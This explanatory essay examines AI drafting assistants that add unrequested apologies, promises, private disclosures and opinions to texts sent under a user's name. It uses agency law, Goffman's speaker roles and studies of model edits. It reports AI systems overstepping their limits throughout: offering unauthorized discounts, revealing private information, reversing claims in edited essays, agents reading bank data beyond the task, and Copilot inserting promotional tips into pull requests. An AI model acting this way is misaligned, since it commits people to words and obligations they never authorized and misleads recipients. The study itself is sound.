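# Unrequested additions by AI assistants that draft in a person's name

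## Drafting a text that someone else will sign

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT to draft emails, reports, briefs and posts that they send or publish under their own names. The assistant may add something the person didn't ask for, such as an apology, a promise, private news or an opinion, and readers will normally assume that all of it comes from the person who signed the text. The question of when an assistant may add such material is easily confused with the question of whether it must tell the person that it has done so.

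### The parties and the steps

The *principal* is the person for whom someone drafts a text and under whose name it goes out. The *drafter* is whoever writes the text for the principal, here usually an AI assistant. The *recipient* is the person who gets the text and may act on it. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, use "principal" in much the same way, for a human communicator who delegates some authority to the AI, as a client does to an agent. They define AI-mediated communication as any communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, extends or generates messages on someone's behalf.

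The company that runs an AI drafter may have interests of its own. Jeff Hancock asked in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) whether an agent that belongs to Google might have an interest adverse to its user's. The article compares such tools to Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man to a woman he himself wanted.

Suppose a principal types, "Tell Dana the report will be two days late." The assistant turns this nine-word request into a draft with a greeting, a sign-off and one or more sentences in between. The principal may or may not read the draft, perhaps changes it or asks for another version, and then approves it. After the email is sent, Dana may move a meeting because of what it says.

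An addition enters at the second step and takes effect at the fourth. The principal can catch it at approval, but only by comparing the draft with the request, which someone who writes the email unaided does not need to do. Dana cannot make that comparison because Dana has never seen the request. Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020 that people commonly did not disclose AI's part in a message, and that recipients presumably believed the sender had written it.

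### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay *Footing* (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981) divides the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles. The *animator*, or "the talking machine", is the body the words come out of. The *author* is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words used to express them. The *principal*, a term he uses "in the legalistic sense", is someone whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said. He calls the three together the "production format" of an utterance.

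Usually one person fills all three roles, and Goffman found this so natural that he kept using "speaker" for the combination. But he lists institutional exceptions. People read prepared scripts aloud and voice opinions they do not hold. A simultaneous interpreter speaks for someone who may be delivering a speech that a third person wrote. *Participation* (2004), an essay in linguistic anthropology, describes a case with a different person in each role, where a press secretary says the words, a speechwriter has written them, and the head of state answers for them.

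Goffman was writing about talk, so applying his scheme to email requires deciding who counts as the animator. Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), gives that role to the person who sends the message. On this reading, the user remains both the animator and the principal, who stands behind the wording, but hands ChatGPT at least part of the author's role of choosing it.

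Goffman defines the author as the one who chooses both the sentiments and the words, so how much of that role passes to the assistant depends on the draft. In the request about Dana, the principal has already chosen the sentiment, which is that the report will be late and by how much. An assistant that writes only "The report will reach you two days later than planned" has chosen just the words. If it adds "I am so sorry about this", it has also chosen a sentiment, which the principal has only approved.

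A person becomes a principal in the delegating sense by asking for something, and the request limits what they delegate. They become a principal in Goffman's sense through the content of the words, so a draft that goes beyond the request commits them to more than they delegated. Dana has little reason to notice. Goffman remarks that listeners commonly hear a plain statement as the speaker's own present belief or intention, and one of his examples is a promise that a job will be done by three o'clock.

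Some users would reject this description. Larsen, a master's student at the University of Copenhagen, had three people aged 28 to 33 draft an email with ChatGPT and then interviewed each of them for about 50 minutes. At first they insisted that the email was their own work, because ChatGPT was a tool that would have produced nothing without their instructions. That argument is good for the content they had asked for but weaker for the rest, since asking for an email does not explain why it contains a particular apology. The interviewees became less sure when they imagined pressing "send", and one said that they had approved the text but that the words were probably not theirs. None of them disowned the email on these grounds, and one said they were responsible for it because their name was on it. A study of three people writing to a fictional recipient cannot show how common this attitude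 is, and they probably felt more distant from the text because Larsen had told them to let ChatGPT supply most of the content.

Goffman warns that even in spontaneous talk, people do not always speak their own words or take the position that the words express. Much business correspondence written without an assistant also consists of formulas that the sender did not compose, and a reader who knows this may not hold the sender to every "delighted" and "deeply sorry". Some of an assistant's additions will be padding of this sort and may commit the principal to very little.

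### Secretaries, speechwriters and law clerks

For centuries, people have signed texts that others wrote. "Secretary" shares a root with "secret", and *The Early Modern Secretary and the Early Modern Archive*, a chapter on the history of the job, describes someone who drafted and copied the master's outgoing letters and literally held the keys to his secrets. Ghostwriting, which Fortune (2026) defines as a paid arrangement for writing under another's name, is more than a century old. In December 2016, five people who had written speeches in the White House, under presidents from Reagan to Obama, met to discuss the work. According to the Miller Center's summary, *Speechwriting in the first year*, poor speechwriters write as if they were the president, while good ones listen until they can hear the president's voice in their heads. Law clerks in the American federal courts draft orders and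 opinions for judges. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* states that no statute defines their duties and that they carry out their judge's instructions. Some judges write their own letters, some sign what a clerk or assistant has prepared, and some leave correspondence entirely to an assistant.

The handbook also says that a clerk's memo for oral argument may include the clerk's own view of the case if the judge asks for one, and that some judges want no views. When a clerk writes to a lawyer in the clerk's own name, the handbook suggests an opening such as "Judge Smith has asked me to advise you", so that the lawyer knows who is writing and for whom. The old office practice of signing "p.p." for an absent employer served the same purpose. An email that an assistant has drafted in the principal's name has no such sign unless someone adds one.

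People who draft a text for someone else to sign influence it whether or not they seek to. Molloy (2019), in *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys*, quotes Richard Posner, like Molloy a federal judge, as saying that whoever does the basic drafting of a document "will have a big impact on the final product". Posner blamed caseloads for judges' dependence on their staff, and Molloy reports that federal district courts resolved 370,013 cases in 2014. All 26 judges Molloy interviewed believed in an "August effect", the trouble that comes with inexperienced new clerks, who mostly start in that month. Molloy concludes that new clerks need closer supervision. Because judges know when their clerks are new, they can read a September draft more warily than one from the following May. Someone using an AI assistant gets no such cue from the date, and the prose is likely to be fluent whether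 or not the draft is sound.

### What changes with an AI drafter

A secretary took longer to write a letter than the employer took to read it, and the effort of writing an extra sentence mildly discouraged padding. An AI assistant produces a draft in seconds, so reading the draft takes longer than writing it. Nearly all the work an extra sentence creates now falls to the principal, who has to check it.

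A popular assistant that apologises too much spreads the habit through the letters of everyone who accepts its drafts, whereas a secretary with the same habit affected only one office's letters. An early form of this concern was about Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers three short answers to an incoming email. Researchers at Cornell found the suggestions overly positive, and Hancock told Stanford HAI that even so simple a bias "has implications at Google scale". One of the article's sample replies, "Tuesday works for me!", makes a small commitment. Still, the user sees the whole reply before choosing it, and Hancock, Naaman and Levy judged that the principal keeps substantial agency in such a system. A commitment is easier to miss in a full-length draft, where it may come after five sentences that are fine.

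An assistant with permission to search the principal's files, or with a memory of earlier conversations, also has a great deal to draw on. Hancock and colleagues described agents that use a person's message history and personal information in this way. This access is partly an advantage. Ken Khachigian, who wrote speeches for Reagan, told the Miller Center panel that he made a point of sitting in on policy discussions, without imposing himself, because seeing the whole picture improved his work. Similarly, an assistant that can open the principal's calendar will get the new delivery date right without asking. But the same access gives it facts that the principal disclosed for some other purpose. Discretion about such facts was a large part of a human secretary's job, and something has to keep them out of a letter that an assistant drafts.

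The last change is that an agent may send a message without the person clicking to approve it. In 2020 Stanford HAI predicted that AI systems might one day send messages with minimal involvement from the user, and Hancock and colleagues gave birthday wishes, scheduling and online dating conversations as examples of what a principal might leave to an unsupervised agent. When an agent sends without asking, the principal either gives no approval or accepts in advance whatever the agent will write. In Goffman's terms, the machine is then the animator as well as the author, and the person is only committed to what the message says. These terms may also apply to actions other than sending messages, such as an agent making a purchase on someone's behalf. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's ideas from speech to all human action.

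### Five drafts of one email

Suppose the Dana in the earlier nine words is a client who is paying for the report, which was originally due on a Thursday. Suppose also that there are five drafts, each of which states the delay correctly and then adds one thing.

| Draft | What it adds | Where the addition comes from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "I'm sorry for the inconvenience." | The conventions of business email |
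| (b) | "The survey data reached us later than expected." | The assistant's inference from messages in the principal's inbox |
| (c) | "We will take 10 per cent off the invoice." | The assistant's guess at what would placate a client |
| (d) | "I have been ill this week." | Another conversation, in which the principal mentioned it |
| (e) | "Please note that the new date is a Saturday." | The calendar |

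The principal didn't ask for any of these sentences, but a reasonable person might welcome any of them in some circumstances. Whether a sentence is true doesn't determine whether it is welcome. Drafts (d) and (e) are both accurate, yet many people who would be glad of (e) would be appalled by (d). The reason in (b) may be right, or the data may have come on time and the principal may have started late. The offer in (c) is neither true nor false when the assistant writes it, but once Dana reads it, the principal has to honour it or take it back.

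The additions also change what Goffman calls the footing between the two correspondents, meaning how speakers align themselves with their hearers. He points out that when we choose the capacity in which we speak, we also partly choose the capacity in which the other person listens. In the bare message, the principal writes as a supplier with a schedule. Offering the discount makes the delay a matter of money and treats Dana as a customer with a grievance, while mentioning the illness treats Dana as someone the principal shares personal news with.

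Two of Larsen's three interviewees objected to the apologies in their drafts, although the apology looks like the most harmless of the five additions. One said that some of the apologies made no sense coming from them to that particular recipient, and the other asked ChatGPT for something less apologetic. Their exercise was to write a note apologizing for failing to turn up, so they had asked for an apology and objected to getting too much of it. The principal in draft (a) has not asked for any apology. However, one interviewee was pleased to find a line about looking forward to working together, which they would have forgotten to write.

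Draft (e) could be useful in the same way, since the principal may not have counted the days. If Dana's office closes at the weekend, a report sent two days late, on Saturday, will reach its reader on Monday, four days after the deadline.

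## What counts as unrequested substance

Of the five sentences an assistant might add to the email to Dana, the one about the discount plainly goes beyond what the principal asked for, but the one about Saturday arguably does not. Explaining the difference requires a few definitions.

### Scope, completion and a test

*Unrequested substance* is any claim, commitment, disclosure or opinion in a draft that lies outside the scope of the request. The *scope* is what the request covers, expressly or by fair implication. "Tell Dana the report will be two days late" expressly covers one fact. By implication it also covers a greeting, a sign-off and anything Dana needs to understand the message, such as the report's title if the principal owes Dana several reports. The title would be a *necessary completion*, which is content that the principal did not state but that the text needs to serve its purpose.

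Everything else the drafter chooses is wording, such as vocabulary, sentence order and formality. "The report will be two days late" and "You will have the report two days after the agreed date" differ only in wording, because Dana learns the same thing from each and can hold the principal to the same commitment.

One test for unrequested substance is whether the text asserts, promises, discloses or takes a side on something the request did not cover. Each can harm the principal in a different way. A false assertion misleads the recipient in the principal's name. A promise burdens the principal whether they keep it or break it. A disclosure can do harm even if it is true, because it tells the recipient something the principal could have withheld. Taking a side puts an opinion on record as the principal's, or concedes a point in a dispute. One sentence may do several of these at once, as "I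 have been ill this week" both asserts and discloses.

Applying the test means reading the draft as Dana would, with only the email to go on. A sentence counts as a promise if Dana could fairly take it as one. The scope of the request, however, depends on the principal's words and whatever else the assistant knows about the principal's aims.

A sentence can fail the test without doing harm. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) define overeagerness as going beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal. They had an AI judge score coding agents separately on how far the agents exceeded the user's mandate and how serious the consequences were. Similarly, discounts of 1 per cent and 10 per cent both fall outside the request about Dana, although the smaller one costs much less.

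### Actual authority

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem with human agents, who also have to work out what someone wants from a few words. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the usual American rule. Under section 2.01, an agent acts with *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or otherwise conveyed, that the principal wants the action taken. The agent must actually hold this belief when acting, and it must be reasonable at that time.

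Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense. One question in the casebook is whether a person told to fix a car's brakes could order parts, or open a research laboratory to invent better brakes. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context.

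*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an office assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. It must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the boss stressed the urgency and left the method open. But the urgency would not have justified adding a cover letter that offered the recipients a refund.

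An agent's authority covers incidental acts as well as strictly necessary ones. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite, the authority of recruiters for a remote chicken-processing plant to hire workers included authority to settle housing and transport. So a commitment isn't automatically out of scope. Detailed instructions leave an agent less room, while a principal who grants broad discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it, including some unwelcome ones. "Write Dana something that will keep the account" gives an assistant more room than the original nine words do.

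In agency law, a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and a recipient may sometimes rely on authority that an agent only appears to have. Neither doctrine changes what the principal had asked for when the drafter wrote the sentence.

These rules do not govern an AI assistant directly, because US law treats software as an instrument. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the Restatement's official commentary, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". According to Wu, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned similarly about Perplexity's shopping assistant in August 2026, holding that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. That ruling concerned a computer-crime statute, and the judges left open what would follow if a provider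 had more control over its assistant.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, though some scholars disagree. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* discusses a case close to drafting, in which someone has the coding tool Cursor update their blog. The paper finds no agency relationship, because Cursor "ghosts" under the user's name instead of acting in its own. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to work for anyone and does not fear penalties, but they still use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

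Actual authority is therefore only a partial analogy here, and using it does not require settling whether an assistant has beliefs. The useful part is the standard of reasonableness, which is whether a sensible person with the same request and background information would conclude that the principal wanted this sentence in the email.

### Why an assistant cannot simply add nothing

A rule against adding anything would be much simpler, but assistants usually have to add something to write a draft. The request about Dana is unusual because it is nearly an email already. Given a more typical request, such as "Write to my landlord about the heating", the assistant must decide whether to report a fault, ask for a repair or complain that the last repair failed. It could ask the principal, but the answer would leave other gaps, such as how soon the principal wants the repair and whether to mention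 the lease.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this transfer of discretion unavoidable, because people hand over tasks in short instructions that do not define how to carry them out. They analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list the ways agents depart from users' expectations. They count exceeding the requested scope as a failure, so they do not treat an incomplete instruction as unlimited permission.

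Some unstated requirements are also much easier to guess than others. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). Each prompt stated only half of its task's requirements, and they checked how often the models met the rest. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. That share rose to 70.7 per cent for format requirements but fell to 22.9 per cent for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The note about Saturday is also conditional, since it is only worth writing when a deadline lands on a weekend.

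Specifying every requirement did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19 per cent as they added requirements to a prompt. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones probably follow long instructions better. But if a principal had to list every requirement for a two-line email, it would be easier to write the email themselves.

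A short statement of limits may still help a good deal. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that gave coding agents harmless tasks. When the researchers deleted the sentence stating what the agent had authority to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. According to the survey, the agent may have been responding to that sentence rather than working out the limits from the task itself. These figures may not hold for emails, but an instruction such as "tell Dana only the new date" takes a few seconds to type.

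Without such a sentence, the assistant has to infer the limits. Developers warn against reading requests too literally or too liberally. One way to avoid both is to apply the Restatement's standard and consider how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the request.

### The five drafts to Dana

Draft (c), "We will take 10 per cent off the invoice", is the easiest to judge. It promises a price cut, which no reasonable reading of a request to announce a delay would include. The judgment would change if the assistant knew that the contract already required a 10 per cent reduction for lateness, because the email would then report an existing obligation. If the principal had only asked earlier whether a discount might help, the promise would still be unrequested. Lim and Neo tested whether coding agents mistake questions for instructions, with users who asked only "how" and "why"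 questions and never requested a change. Of the three models tested, Kimi K3 made this mistake most often, at about twice the rate of the next-highest model.

Draft (d), "I have been ill this week", discloses something private that Dana doesn't need in order to plan for the delay. The Restatement's confidentiality rule, section 8.05, does not clearly prohibit this, because it forbids agents to use a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's, and here the assistant uses it to help the principal. The objection to draft (d) is about scope, since section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also defines overreach by scope. In the study, an agent had a scripted day of 18 actions, of which the day's goals required 11. The other seven counted as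 overreach, including reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, although the user might well have found that helpful.

Draft (b) explains the delay with "The survey data reached us later than expected", a cause the principal never mentioned. An announcement of a delay doesn't need a reason, so this is not a necessary completion. The sentence also blames whoever supplied the data. If that was Dana's own office, the principal has accused a client.

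The apology in draft (a), "I'm sorry for the inconvenience", is usually a formality, like the greeting, because Dana learns nothing from it. But if Dana and the principal have been arguing for a week about who held up the work, Dana could fairly read the apology as an admission, and the assistant has conceded a point on the principal's behalf.

Draft (e), "Please note that the new date is a Saturday", assumes that "two days" meant two calendar days after the original Thursday deadline. If the principal meant two working days, the report is due on Monday and the email gives Dana the wrong date. If the assistant knows that this principal always counts in working days, that is what "two days" means. Otherwise the note, which seems only to spell out the request, resolves an ambiguity that only the principal can settle.

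### Harder cases

Many changes to a principal's message concern a subject that the request did mention. Suppose the principal types, "Tell Sam I won't join the committee", and the draft reads, "Thank you so much for thinking of me! I'm not sure I can commit to this at the moment." The draft is more polite, but it also expresses a doubt that the principal does not have, so Sam may keep the seat open and ask again next month. The test catches this change only if "something the request did not cover" means a particular claim or position, rather than a subject. The assistant could have softened the message without weakening the refusal by writing, "Thank you for thinking of me, but I won't be joining."

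Small changes to a hedge can do the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) prints a student's sentence about self-driving cars beside a revision by a Claude Haiku model asked to fix only the grammar. The student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". The model dropped "perhaps". It also wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison and leaves the conclusion without a reason, and it added that America would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A request for grammar corrections covers none of these changes. Deleting "perhaps" is the easiest to overlook, but it turns a tentative judgment into a firm one, which the student would have to defend if questioned about the essay in class.

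With contracts, by contrast, custom favors additions, because a person who asks for "a standard consulting agreement" wants clauses that they could not have listed. The agreement needs a fee and a description of the work, so clauses on these are necessary completions, though the assistant still has to get the figures from the principal or leave blanks. Other clauses may be common but fall outside what the principal authorized. In one of the casebook's exercises, an agent has authority to sign a purchase agreement for rare gaming books, but not to accept a clause in it that would send the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them instead of a court. The exercise borrows from *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court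 held that the lawyer lacked authority to do so. A clause that an assistant adds because it is common in model contracts may likewise give up a right that the principal never thought about.

Correcting a figure is a difficult case because the principal's words may conflict with their aims. Suppose the principal asks for a note telling the board that sales rose 12 per cent, but a spreadsheet the assistant can open shows 11.2. The principal presumably wants to give the board the right number, which favours the correction. But they may have chosen 12 for a reason the spreadsheet doesn't show, such as leaving out a product the company no longer sells. If the assistant writes 11.2, the principal is asserting a figure they did not choose, so the change is unrequested substance even if 11.2 is right. Fixing a spelling mistake in the same sentence is not, because it doesn't change the claim.

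Under the test, an omission counts as unrequested substance only if it leads the recipient to believe something new. Suppose the principal asks the assistant to tell Dana that the report will be late and will lack its appendix, but the draft mentions only the delay. The assistant has mainly failed to do the job, but the shorter email may also make a new claim by implication. Dana will expect a complete report on the new date, because people who announce a delay normally mention anything else that has gone wrong. Leaving out a compliment that the principal wanted in the email would have no such effect, and would be an ordinary mistake.

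### Whether wording and substance come apart

A sceptic could reply that these cases defeat the distinction. If "won't" and "not sure I can" differ in substance, every choice of words may change the substance to some degree, and no drafter can choose words without affecting what the principal has said. Goffman's account of the author does not explain how to separate the sentiments from the words. Abdulhai and colleagues partly support this view when they conclude that language models cannot help with writing without altering its meaning or reducing the writer's creative expression.

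Their example shows only that the model changed more than the wording, not that there is no line between wording and substance. Anyone who compares the student's sentence with the revision can see that the comparison has flipped, and how to correct the grammar without flipping it. People also rely on the distinction whenever they pass on a message in their own words. A receptionist who reports that "the dentist is running half an hour behind" has not misrepresented a dentist who said, "Tell them I'll be thirty minutes late."

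The sceptic is right that the distinction is a matter of degree and depends on who is reading. A practical test is whether the recipient could fairly act differently, or hold the principal to something different, because of the change. This test is clear for promises and private facts, where a reader can usually point to the added detail, such as a discount or an illness. It is fairly clear for factual claims, as long as the drafter treats words like "perhaps" as part of the claim. It is least reliable for tone, because the same phrase can be a courtesy to one recipient and a concession to another, and the assistant may know very little about the relationship.

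Lim and Neo faced a similar difficulty with coding agents and had their judges mark a verdict as a "tough call" when an action was close to the limit of what the user had authorized. A drafting assistant needs a similar third answer. For example, "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" would be a tough call whenever the assistant cannot tell whether Dana and the principal are already arguing over who caused the delay.

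## How much AI drafting tools add or change

To measure how often assistants add unrequested substance, researchers need the principal's request, the resulting draft and the principal's opinion of each addition. Most studies so far have had only the first two, so they can measure how much a text differs from what the principal wrote or asked for, but not how much of that difference the principal would have accepted.

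### Light edits to finished essays

Abdulhai and colleagues ran an experiment with 86 student essays, including the one in which a Claude Haiku model reversed a comparison about self-driving cars. The essays come from a dataset that other researchers collected in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The dataset also contains a human expert's comments on each draft and the student's own revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with one of five instructions: fix the grammar, make minimal edits, revise generally, complete the essay or expand it. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own, which responded to the same comments.

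The researchers compared the essays' meanings using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. The shift was largest when the models were told to complete or expand the essay, but it also appeared when they were allowed only to fix grammar or make minimal edits.

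The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. The students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

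Many of these changes are probably only in wording, since embeddings reflect style as well as content. But adding an adjective can also add a claim, as when an assistant changes "delay" to "brief delay". One student's paragraph about Google's self-driving cars mentioned *Back to the Future* and took no position on the technology. Asked to expand it, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the film and added the vague opinion that widespread use of the cars "presents a complex dual potential". A request to expand a paragraph invites new material, but not necessarily a new opinion.

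Some of the changes may have been requested, because the experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as word choice. A model told to fix only the grammar might also have had a comment asking for a stronger argument. The comments cannot explain all the changes, however, since the models changed the essays' emotional vocabulary even more when they received no comments.

### Opinions in drafts written from scratch

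Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of that group used it little or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of the text. These heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely than the people who had no assistant to submit an essay that took neither side, as classified by an AI model.

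That figure could mislead because the experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how heavily people relied on it. People with no strong opinion about money may be the most willing to let a model write about it. The experiment also compared essays by different people, so it does not show that the assistant replaced anyone's opinion with a neutral one. Heavy users did, however, often submit a noncommittal answer to a question that invited them to choose.

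A peer review is meant to give the signer's opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to an AI. The AI reviews gave higher scores, with a reported average of 4.43 compared with 4.13, although the abstract describes the gap as a full point. The AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, while human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness. These differences concern what the signer appears to value in research. The analysis did not include the reviewers' prompts, and some reviewers may have told the assistant what score to give.

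A draft can also overstate an opinion that the principal has already expressed. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to write a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents. The scientists first edited an outline, whose key findings gave "medium confidence" that the currents had weakened since the mid-twentieth century. The assistant then expanded the outline into a draft, which said that there was a scientific consensus on the weakening and that human activity was a significant cause. The scientists changed this to say that the currents "may have weakened". They also removed an invented statement that the report covered knowledge up to "late 2023, early 2024". The report needed a cut-off date, but the assistant had guessed it.

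### Damage over long editing jobs

People often ask an assistant to revise the same document many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this for 19 models, using real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, fiction and crystallography. They used tasks that a second instruction can undo. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Ten such pairs make a sequence of 20 edits, and after each pair a program scores the document's similarity to the original out of 100.

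| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost about 25 points on average. The scoring program weights the parts of a document by importance, so this does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40 per cent each and the tips for 20, and changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot. Single rounds that each lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Other rounds left the document almost perfect, so a few clean edits are weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

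These results are only indirect evidence about additions. Laban and colleagues counted the items in each document before and after a round, then classed any drop as deletion and the rest of the damage as corruption. Most of the damage was deletion for weaker models and corruption for the strongest. An invented expense and an altered one would both count as corruption, so the figures do not show how much of the damage was new material.

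Someone sending Dana a short email faces much less risk than the last column suggests. On documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits, compared with 59.9 on documents ten times as long. The simulation also had no user who could correct errors between edits. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and later models probably do less damage, since GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high as the tested version of GPT-4o, which came out 16 months earlier.

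### How often people wanted the additions

The climate scientists worked with their assistant through 104 versions of the text. Buck and colleagues report that the assistant sometimes edited "more than required". In one case, a scientist supplied the exact text of a section and asked the assistant to format it as paragraphs without bullet points. The assistant did so but also renumbered and reordered the citations throughout the document. One scientist complained that earlier versions of the tool made unrelated changes, though the problem lessened substantially during the project.

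Buck and colleagues had Gemini estimate how much of each revision came from the AI and how much from the scientists. On average, it attributed 25.4 per cent of the content to the AI, but only 5 per cent in the revision with the renumbered citations. Nobody validated these estimates, and they combine material the scientists had requested with changes they had not. Unrequested edits in an accepted revision counted towards the AI's share whether the scientist liked them or merely tolerated them.

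The scientists in the study retained 93.9 per cent of the sentences in the assistant's draft report, but that does not necessarily mean they liked what it wrote. A sentence counted as retained if any sentence in the final report expressed the same theme, so the sentence about consensus counted even though the scientists had withdrawn its claim. The final report was also more than twice as long as the draft, and 58.3 per cent of its sentences had no counterpart in the draft.

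An assistant may also leave the writing to the user and only suggest what to add. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025), 60 people described a working day and its frustrations for software designers. Forty of them could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet for short suggestions. The researchers traced 105 passages, in texts by 31 of the 40, to these suggestions. Many participants were grateful, especially those who had not known how to begin. Eight of the ten best-rated texts came from people with the assistant.

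One participant noticed that the assistant suggested additions but never cuts, and Stadler and colleagues agreed that this was a significant drawback. The tool also displayed an estimate of how complete the text was, and some people tried to reach 100 per cent. One user experience expert covered the essentials early on but kept following suggestions even after reaching the character limit. The two raters gave the resulting text 22.1 out of 100, the lowest score in the study. Each suggestion may have seemed reasonable by itself, so asking this person about them one at a time might have made the additions seem more welcome than the quality of the finished text justified.

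Satisfaction with a whole text is also a poor guide to what people think of its parts. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without help. They may have accepted the loss of voice because the task was easier, or may not have cared much about the essay. None of these studies had participants mark which additions they would have kept, so we can't estimate from them what share were welcome. A study of real emails would need to collect these judgments soon after the principal sees each draft, while they still remember what they wanted.

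### Promotional text in pull requests

The additions so far were attempts to do what the user wanted, but in March 2026 developers found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had been adding product recommendations to pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a description for reviewers. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and also added a line to the description recommending Raycast, a productivity tool, as a quick way to start Copilot tasks. The same line appeared in more than 11,000 pull requests.

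heise online's *Advertisement or tip?* reports that the news site Neowin found a hidden label for "Copilot coding agent tips" beside the tip text. Neowin counted 1.5 million pull requests with tips of some kind, including tips for Slack and Microsoft Teams. Raycast had apparently not commissioned the tip that mentioned it. The label and the identical wording suggest that Copilot's software inserted a prepared text, rather than that a language model generated the recommendation, so experiments on the model alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

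GitHub removed the tips, but its employees gave different explanations for them. Tim Rogers, who worked on the coding agent, wrote that the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent and that including them was "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, told Windows Central that GitHub did not carry advertisements and that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context. He had also written on X that the tips were acceptable in pull requests that Copilot created itself, but became "icky" when Copilot added them to any pull request it touched.

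These accounts can both be true. GitHub may have chosen to put tips in Copilot's own pull requests, and a programming error may then have spread them to other people's. Windows Latest (2026) found partial support for this in GitHub's release notes of 24 March, which said that users could now ask Copilot to change an existing pull request directly. Previously, Copilot had opened a separate pull request on top of the existing one. The counts do not distinguish between pull requests that Copilot created and those that people wrote, so it is unclear how many developers had a tip inserted into their own words.

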